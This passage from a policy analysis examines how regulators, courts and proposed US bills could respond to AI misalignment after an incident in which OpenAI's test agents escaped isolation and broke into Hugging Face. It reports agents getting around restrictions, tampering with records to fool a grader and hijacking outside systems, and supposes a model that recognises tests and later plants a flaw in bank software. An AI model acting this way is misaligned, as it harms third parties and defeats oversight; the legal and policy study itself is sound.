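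The AI Office also had little leverage in July. The duty to report had applied for almost a year, but as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains, the office could engage with developers only informally until 2 August. By then, OpenAI had shut down the last version of its research model. The prospect of fines may still have encouraged the company to cooperate, but there is no way to tell how much.

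After that date, the office could demand answers. On 1 September the Commission said it had sent information requests to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Its later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports.

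### Help by invitation

People who would leave misalignment to the companies can point to how much OpenAI disclosed. It went public a day after linking its agents to the break-in. Just over six weeks after the attack ended, it published a detailed chronology that included embarrassing decisions by its staff. Axios reported that it also delayed the release of its Astra model while it reviewed its safety practices. No American statute clearly required the disclosures or the delay.

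The outside investigation was valuable too. OpenAI invited the three investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 full transcripts and let them analyse the data with its models for free. Their report corrected the early account of the agents' motive, which affects how to prevent a repeat. Hiding the answers better might have been enough if the agents had wanted only the answers, but they wanted to fool the grader, so developers also need to find and remove impossible tasks and watch for agents that tamper with their records.

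But OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. The investigators could not question the main model involved, and they had no remit to judge the company's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its findings, but a public investigator with a legal right to the evidence would not have had to worry about whether companies would invite it again.

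OpenAI's disclosure of this incident was also less voluntary than it sounds. Hugging Face had already announced the breach and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems, so staying silent would have been risky. The hijackings of RubyGems and the German wiki are a better test of voluntary disclosure, and the public learned about them from outside researchers. Either OpenAI knew about them and did not say so publicly, or its monitoring had missed them. A stronger reporting duty would have helped if OpenAI knew, but if it did not, the company would also have needed a duty to look for such incidents.

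A reporting duty alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. If the alert of 27 June had counted as such an incident, the report would have been due on 12 July, the day after agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A report on the events of 26 May would have been due a month before the attack, but California's law gives the officials who receive it no power to halt a test. The officials could have asked questions, which might have brought the message board to the attention of OpenAI's leaders.

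A rule about monitoring and stopping agents would have been more directly useful. OpenAI now plans something similar. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. It also intends to clarify who has the authority to stop work after a misalignment incident. These changes are sensible, but they are company policy, so OpenAI can weaken them without breaking the law.

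American authorities had to look for other ways to get information. MIT Technology Review's September article *Who's liable when AI agents go rogue?*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that existing AI laws don't let governments demand information about anything short of a catastrophe. Of the three states with reporting laws, only Illinois requires outside audits, and those don't start until 2028.

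Alabama, Montana and 15 other states demanded information from OpenAI under consumer protection laws, as did California. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and a group of House Democrats asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident logs. Nguyen and colleagues also list an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. Some of these bodies can compel a company to answer, as California did with a subpoena before it sued in November. But consumer protection laws are meant for companies that cheat their customers, and Hugging Face was the victim of a test it had never agreed to take part in.

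## Who can be held liable when a misaligned system causes harm

People who doubt that misalignment needs its own rules can argue that companies are already liable for the harm they cause. A court can make a factory owner pay for a boiler explosion without settling why the boiler failed. If courts can treat AI the same way, lawmakers could leave researchers to study misalignment and let courts decide who pays for the harm it causes.

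American law offers four main kinds of claim, and none of them generally requires proof that a person intended the harm.

| Claim | Who can bring it | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The injured party | The defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm that the law compensates |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The injured party | The activity is very risky even when everyone is careful, is not in common use, and caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous |
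| Consumer protection, under California's Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, and people who lost money or property | The business did something unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, such as making statements likely to deceive the public |
| Public nuisance | Public authorities, and sometimes people with a special injury | The defendant substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares |

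### Negligence

When an employee does wrong in the course of a job, the employer usually has to pay, even if its managers were careful. So if a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have been liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) that the law does not yet treat an AI agent that way. A victim instead has to show that someone who built or ran the agent was careless. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would probably fail, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless.

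American judges sometimes define carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than *P* × *L*, where *L* is the size of the possible loss and *P* is how much the precaution lowers its probability. Suppose that pausing a hacking test to repair its isolation costs $1 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million break-in from 6% to 1%. The pause prevents $2.5 million of expected harm, so a company that skips it is careless under the formula.

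The formula requires an estimate of *P*, the probability of harm. OpenAI's staff had seen agents get around the company's restrictions weeks before the break-in, so a claimant could argue that the risk was obvious. But if a model has passed its tests and shown no warning signs, the two sides' experts could give very different probabilities, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between them.

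A company generally pays only for harm it could have foreseen, so the lack of any precedent might have helped OpenAI in court. Calo expects later defendants to find that argument much harder to make. Victims may not always have to explain a model's behaviour. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light. A court can infer from this that somebody was at fault, without examining the car's data.

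The type of harm can be a bigger obstacle, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a gas leak sue in negligence for the income they lost when residents moved out. Hugging Face's losses were probably mostly financial too, though it could have argued that the agents also damaged its systems.

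Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, and he asked policymakers to think about the legal framework for this kind of risk. A negligence case needs a victim willing to bring it, and a company may have good commercial reasons not to sue one of the most important firms in its industry.

### California's lawsuit

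A public prosecutor can sue without the victim's cooperation. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance.

Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company removes some safeguards during testing while assuring the public that it keeps its tests under strict control. If those assurances were likely to deceive people, they could count as a fraudulent business practice.

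Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state contends that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The count doesn't measure how serious each incident was. Bonta wants more detail, and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, even an official with subpoena power can struggle to get evidence.

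The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. It also wants the company to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

The size of that penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted a million misled customers the same way, the total would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, where the trial judge had counted each misleading marketing communication as a separate violation.

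OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). By early December there was no public report of a formal answer from OpenAI or of any ruling, so the allegations remain unproven.

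Neither claim fits misalignment well. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so it would be harder to bring against a developer that promised less. California's transparency law limits this way of avoiding liability by requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks.

The nuisance claim depends on whether unsafe testing interferes with a right the public shares. Bonta contends that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service that relies on computers or the internet. OpenAI could answer that breaking into one company's servers is a private wrong. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465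 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, finding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product.

### The other investigations

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to the Axios source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The commission also plans to make executives testify. The requests for marketing materials suggest that the FTC, too, may focus on whether the companies kept their promises to customers.

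MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that a group of 15 states, led by Iowa, told OpenAI in August to preserve everything relating to the intrusion. Their letter makes it riskier for OpenAI to delete a log that might later matter in court, though it does not accuse the company of wrongdoing.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and deceptive practices among the claims. Lawyers often combine claims like this because a court may reject some of them. Florida can also make a case about consumers more easily than California can, since people used ChatGPT themselves.

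### Treating advanced AI like dynamite

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School would have courts decide liability without asking whether the developer was careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected even when the crew takes every precaution. The law calls such activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous, and whoever carries them out is generally liable for the resulting harm, however careful they were.

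Porcaro argues that guardrails on AI will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure will remain. Under his proposal, a victim could recover the full loss from either the company hosting a model or the user running it. Judges and juries would no longer have to study the latest research to decide what reasonable care involves.

In the earlier example, pausing the test left a 1% chance of a $50 million break-in, or $500,000 of expected harm. Under negligence, if no further precaution is worth its cost, a developer that pauses has taken reasonable care and would owe nothing if the break-in happened. Under strict liability, it would owe the full $50 million. A developer that expected to gain only $300,000 from the test would therefore go ahead under negligence but cancel the test under strict liability.

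Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally reserved this doctrine for physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. He thinks they might extend it, or that state legislatures could do so. The doctrine also requires that an activity not be in common use, which is another difficulty because AI is now an everyday product. The proposal would be easier to defend if it covered only unusual activities, such as running hundreds of hacking agents with some safeguards switched off.

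He calls the OpenAI case a "perfect example", but it fits ordinary negligence at least as well. OpenAI could have stopped the test after the June alert, so the break-in doesn't show that such tests are dangerous even when everyone is careful. Strict liability would matter more where a developer had taken every reasonable precaution.

A broader objection is that heavy liability would slow useful innovation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that it could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt", and notes that vaccine makers and rocket companies received legal waivers. Software firms have benefited from paying for little of the harm they cause, but other people bear that harm, and a waiver makes them subsidise the product. Lawmakers who think the subsidy is worthwhile could compensate victims from public funds, as the United States does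 for some vaccine injuries.

### Charging for near misses

Even under strict liability, victims can't recover more than the defendant can pay. If a company worth $100 billion causes a $1 trillion disaster, it goes bankrupt and the victims bear most of the loss. The company therefore has too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes, because it can lose at most $100 billion however much damage it does.

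In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil proposes making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If a system causes a small harm that the company can pay for, but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Let *q* be the annual chance of a catastrophe, *H* the harm it would do, *W* the most the company could pay, and *n* the annual chance of a near miss. The company escapes *q*(*H* − *W*) of expected loss each year. To charge it for that loss through near misses, a court would have to award

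*q*(*H* − *W*) / *n*

each time one occurred. With invented values of *q* = 0.01%, *H* = $1 trillion, *W* = $100 billion and *n* = 10%, the company escapes $90 million a year, so each near miss should cost it an extra $900 million.

A company might reduce its near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. It could stop its agents from hacking strangers, for instance, without addressing their tendency to deceive. Weil therefore wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one.

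Besides punitive damages, he would impose strict liability and require more insurance as models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurers would then have a reason to measure the risk and charge reckless developers more. But Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has no reason to insure against it.

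The proposal faces several problems:

- Nobody knows *q*. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to extinction forecasts apply here too, and a tenfold error in *q* produces a tenfold error in the award.
- The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, the award in the example would be 90 times that. The Court has let judges consider harm that could have happened, but it is unclear whether they would accept a catastrophe this unlikely.
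- A company facing a $900 million penalty has a strong reason to hide near misses.
- Somebody still has to sue. The Hugging Face break-in was arguably the kind of warning Weil has in mind, and the victim declined.

Weil concedes that the approach would not work well if warnings are rare. A misaligned system might wait until it could do serious damage and cause no small accidents first, in which case its developer would pay nothing before the catastrophe. His proposal therefore works better against careless deployment than against deliberate concealment by a model, which some researchers worry about most.

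### Whether "misaligned" excuses the company

Nguyen and colleagues think investigators should not start by asking why a model misbehaved. They object to "rogue" and "misaligned" because both words suggest that a machine acted on its own intentions, whereas people at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules for some tests and restarted the work after agents had taken over part of the company's systems. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards. Companies are already held responsible for such failures. They warn that an investigator who treats the incident as a puzzle about AI may help the company present it as unforeseeable.

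OpenAI's reply to California gives some support to the view that talk of misalignment can obscure human responsibility. Pusateri spoke of "misaligned model activity" and of a challenge that the whole industry has identified, which draws attention away from the decision to restart the tests. Bonta took a similar view at his press conference, saying "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", as Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

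Recent cases also suggest that juries can judge a technology company by its own decisions. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses verdicts against Meta in New Mexico and California. The New Mexico jury saw evidence that the company had disregarded employees' warnings. According to the article, both juries considered whether Meta's own design had made the harm foreseeable, and neither had to decide whether Meta was responsible for what a particular predator had posted.

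But evidence of misalignment can also strengthen the case against a company. Under a common law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable for a bite if they already knew the dog was dangerous. Bonta reasons similarly, alleging that OpenAI was well aware that its models often take deceptive and destructive actions to complete their tasks. Investigators who ignored research on misalignment would lose some of their best evidence that the harm was foreseeable. They might also recommend the wrong fixes, because preventing a repeat depends partly on knowing that the agents were trying to fool a grader.

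The argument is strongest when an ordinary safeguard has plainly failed, as one did in July. Suppose instead that a developer tests a coding model with the best available methods, monitors it and follows up every alert. The model recognises the tests, behaves well in them, and later plants a flaw in a bank's software that costs the bank $20 million. The bank would struggle to prove negligence, because no manager ignored a warning or switched off a safeguard, and Nguyen and colleagues might find no conventional hazard to point to. A court could hold the developer liable only under some form of strict liability or for breaching a specific duty.

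### Where liability runs out

Courts award damages after the harm occurs, although the prospect of paying them can encourage care beforehand. California sued four months after the break-in, which is quick for a case this complex, but a trial could take years. Developers may release several more generations of models before the case is decided.

A judge who found OpenAI's testing to be a public nuisance could order changes before another company suffered a break-in, but the order would have to be clear enough to obey. A judge could order OpenAI to stop a test when agents escape their isolation, but an order not to train misaligned models would raise the same problems as a statute in defining misalignment and testing for it.

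Some harm is also too large for any court to repair. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act capped the industry's liability in return for compulsory insurance. Operators must now also pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. Congress could create a similar scheme for AI, which would compensate more victims than a bankrupt developer could. But no fund could compensate people for a permanent loss of control over AI.

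Courts can set safety standards, but usually one case at a time and after something has gone wrong. In 1928 two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to pick up the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied one. An appeals court still held the owners liable in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. OpenAI therefore can't avoid liability merely by showing that other labs have the same problem.

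The tug owners could have bought a radio, though. Similarly, if an AI developer's monitoring is poor, a court can point to better monitoring. But if the fault lies in a model's aims and no known method would have found or corrected it, the court has no such precaution to point to and can't say what a careful developer would have done.

Legislation can fill part of this gap. California courts generally presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and so caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent. A statute that required developers to stop agents after a serious alert would therefore help victims as well as regulators. Under such a statute, Hugging Face could have relied on the ignored alert of 27 June without first persuading a jury that a reasonable developer would have stopped the test.

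## Deciding in advance what evidence triggers which rule

Lawmakers could pass a strict rule now that takes effect only when someone finds specified evidence of danger. Such a finding is called a trigger. No substantive rule would apply before the evidence arrived, as people who want to wait for the science prefer. The law would also say in advance who had to act on the evidence and what they had to do, which addresses the fear that nobody would act.

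### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or government commits in advance that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the model will be delayed until they are. In his main example, the ability is guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard is making sure users can't easily get the model to do it.

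People can agree to an if-then commitment without agreeing on when a model will gain the ability that triggers it, or whether one ever will. A sceptic who thinks it won't happen expects the commitment to be very little burden. A developer that knows which safeguard it will need can also start building it early. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, expected the first commitments to be rough and hoped that regulation could build on them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks both follow the if-then pattern.

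In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in Science in 2024, Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors also called for government policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would apply if AI advanced quickly and would relax if progress slowed. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities.

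Both proposals mainly use capabilities as triggers, because capabilities are easier to measure than a model's aims. A trigger for misalignment could be a capability that would make a misaligned model dangerous, such as the ability to evade monitoring, or an event, such as an agent disabling its monitor. A score on an alignment test would be a poorer choice, because the model may recognise the test.

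The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early on poor evidence and acting too late on good evidence. One response is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a rule. The first edition, from January 2025, noted that some risk management frameworks try to ease the dilemma by tying specific safeguards to new evidence of risk.

A trigger lets lawmakers do the slow work of legislating early and impose most of the burden later. But it doesn't help them predict which safeguards will work, so it is safer to specify a result, such as stopping an agent within an hour, than a particular method.

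### The parts of a trigger

American stock exchanges already use triggers. If the S&P 500 stock index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and after a 20% fall it stops for the day. The fall is hard to dispute because everyone can see the index and no single company controls it.

The developer holds most of the evidence about misalignment, and experts may disagree about what it means. A law might, for example, require developers to suspend any agent that had disabled its monitoring without permission. The table shows what could go wrong with each part of this rule.

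| Part | In this example | If the developer controls the evidence | If people dispute the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | An agent disabled its monitoring | The developer kept too few logs to show it | The developer blames an ordinary software fault |
| Reporter | The developer | Staff decide that the event doesn't count | The developer waits until it is certain |
| Judge | A government agency | The agency sees only selected transcripts | Experts give opposite readings, and the agency can't choose between them |
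| Action | Suspend the agent | The agency can't tell whether every copy has stopped | The agency settles for a warning |
| Deadline | The agency decides within a week | The developer sends the key documents on the sixth day | The week ends without a decision |
| Appeal | A court reviews the suspension | The court relies on the same incomplete record | The agent keeps running until the court rules |

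Lawmakers can fix some of these problems by accepting reports from more than one source. In July, Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to announce the break-in. If only the developer could have reported it, the trigger would have depended on OpenAI noticing what its agents had done. Employees and outside evaluators could report too, if the law gave them a safe way to do so and let the agency demand logs.

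A law also has to specify what happens if the evaluator misses the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that would require the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards to evaluate models before release. The centre couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished in time. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up. Under such a rule, developers could release models before an understaffed agency had finished evaluating them. If missing the deadline blocked the release instead, the same agency could hold up safe models for months.

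When people dispute a finding, the judge doesn't need certainty to act. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *K* the cost of suspending it unnecessarily, and *L* the loss that suspending a dangerous model would prevent. Suspension is worthwhile if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*, which is the same as

*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*).

Suppose a brief suspension costs $100 million and the possible loss is $10 billion. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 1%. For a permanent ban that costs $5 billion, the chance would have to be above 33%. These figures are invented, and a real judge would have to guess at the chance of danger and the size of the loss. But the calculation supports allowing short suspensions on weaker evidence than long ones.

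### How far AI moves while lawmakers work

Writing the rule in advance matters more if AI changes much faster than the law. METR measures AI progress partly by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

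If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months. The last column shows how much less they would grow if each doubling took seven months.

| Delay | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Horizon, starting from 27 hours | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 33 hours | 1.1 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours | 3.3 times |
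| 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours | 11 times |

By the time a law that took 12 months was in place, AI systems would therefore be able to do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. After 24 months, they could do tasks that take a person well over a year of full-time work.

The trend may not last that long. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post from early 2026, also put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizeable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. METR's November figure suggests the slowdown had not yet begun.

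Task length measures capability, not misalignment. An agent that can work alone for a year might do exactly what its developer intended. But if it is misaligned, it can do more before anyone checks its work, so an increase in task length could reasonably trigger stricter monitoring even without evidence that the agent is misaligned.

Actual laws have taken between one and five years to come into force. California's Senate Bill 53 took just under 12 months. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The process took almost 23 months if counted from February 2024, when its vetoed predecessor, Senate Bill 1047, was introduced.

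The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for those models began a year later. The Commission could fine the models' developers only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

Disagreements about definitions cause some of the delay. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, notes that seemingly small differences over definitions and scope have often seriously hindered legislation. Lawmakers would still need time to agree on a trigger, but they could do so before an emergency. If the law already existed and an agency needed a month to apply it, horizons would grow by about a fifth between the finding and the action, instead of tenfold.

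A fixed threshold can also become obsolete before it takes effect. Suppose Congress began work today on strict rules that would apply once public models reached a horizon of 100 hours. At the current pace, models would reach it in about seven months. If the bill took a year to pass, its rules would apply immediately, and lawmakers who had voted for it as a precaution for the distant future might try to repeal it. An agency could revise the threshold as models improved, though developers would then lobby the agency.

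### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. It contains nearly every part of a trigger:

1. The finding is a "covered incident". This can be a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions or abilities from a monitor, or escaping control. It can also be unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
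2. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
3. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides whether an incident has occurred, acting through the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.
4. The Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to shutting the model down, and CISA must verify that the company has complied. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.
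5. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. If it gets no answer within five days, the request fails. The order stays in force in the meantime, and the company can also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill lets the government gather evidence itself, including by subpoena, so it depends less than a voluntary scheme on what the developer chooses to hand over. But the Secretary has no deadline for deciding whether an incident has occurred and no duty to act if one has. Bengio and his co-authors wanted automatic triggers, whereas the bill leaves both decisions to a political appointee.

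The bill defines loss of control partly as a model pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That is also hard to check, because it requires knowing the model's aims. The bill's examples are easier to check, such as a model changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. The government could reply that the test no longer counted as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs. But the bill sets no such condition for other structured testing. OpenAI could also argue that the bill covers a company only if it makes the technology available to others,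 and the main model in the attack was never meant for release. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before the public knew about OpenAI's role. CISA could update some definitions. The sponsors could close the larger gap by covering any test in which a model reaches an outside system without permission.

### The FRONTIER Act and the draft it came from

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. It would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, who praised the draft's attention to loss of control but said this did not justify overriding state safeguards. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do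 Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought blocking state laws so broadly would make it do more harm than good.

The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The bill would still override new state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risk. The sponsors aimed this provision at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

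According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor with access to unredacted records at any time. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

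The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. This handles disputed evidence sensibly, because the government could act briefly on a suspicion but would have to support that suspicion to keep acting.

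Because the bill covers internal use, it could apply to a model like the one OpenAI never meant to release. But its threshold is much higher than the kill-switch bill's. The risk must be present or impending, and it must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An auditor who had seen the agents' message board in June might have been alarmed but unable to say that the risk met this threshold.

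The developer would also choose its own auditor, which might hesitate to refer a client to the government. To limit this conflict, the bill provides for licensing of auditors, penalties for material misrepresentations and a yearly report to Congress on auditors' independence from the industry. An agency could reduce the conflict further by assigning auditors to developers.

The two bills might conflict if both passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary, using an emergency power, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, while Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security shut down a model after an incident. An incident could easily be evidence of such a risk, so Congress would need to decide which department was in charge before an emergency happened.

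### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025, well before the break-in. It would set up a programme in the Energy Department to test for risks including loss of control and scheming. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

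The bill would thus give officials the evidence they need for a trigger, but it does not include one. A developer would breach the bill by refusing to be tested, but not by releasing a model that did badly on the tests. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, and they would take effect only if Congress passed them. If AI time horizons kept growing at the rate METR currently estimates, they would increase almost tenfold before the recommendation was due.

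For people who think misalignment isn't ready for binding rules, this sequence is better than most of their own proposals because it makes developers cooperate with the research. It would work better if the bill specified an interim response to an alarming result, such as a 30-day suspension while Congress or an agency considered the result.

### Where the bills stood in December

The incidents and warnings from AI company staff gave the bills new momentum in September. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, writing that industry-led evaluations were "not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders, asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than companies, compulsory independent audits, and for Congress to let states go further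 (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories did not specify which agency should decide or which findings should lead to which actions. That is normal for an open letter, but it left the hardest drafting choices to Congress.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What they could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | Order a model restricted or shut down after an incident | Introduced in July, not law |
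| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary, after an auditor's referral or on the Secretary's own finding | Suspend or restrict a model for a limited period | Introduced in July, not law |
| Great American AI Act | Commerce, in the part that became the FRONTIER Act | See the FRONTIER Act | Discussion draft, not law |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary, on testing; Congress, on permanent rules | Require tests and recommend rules | Introduced in September 2025, not law |
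| September coalition letter | The government, with no agency specified | Set and enforce standards | A request, not a bill |

The main obstacle was political. President Trump called the warnings a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a different bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would advance. The House then recessed for six weeks, until after the November election. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

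The executive branch can sometimes act without a new law, but it has to improvise. In June, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. The Commerce Department responded quickly with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, including American customers, until the department lifted the controls later that month. The finding concerned misuse rather than misalignment, but the episode shows the value of deciding in advance which rule a finding should trigger.

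### Limits proposed by the companies

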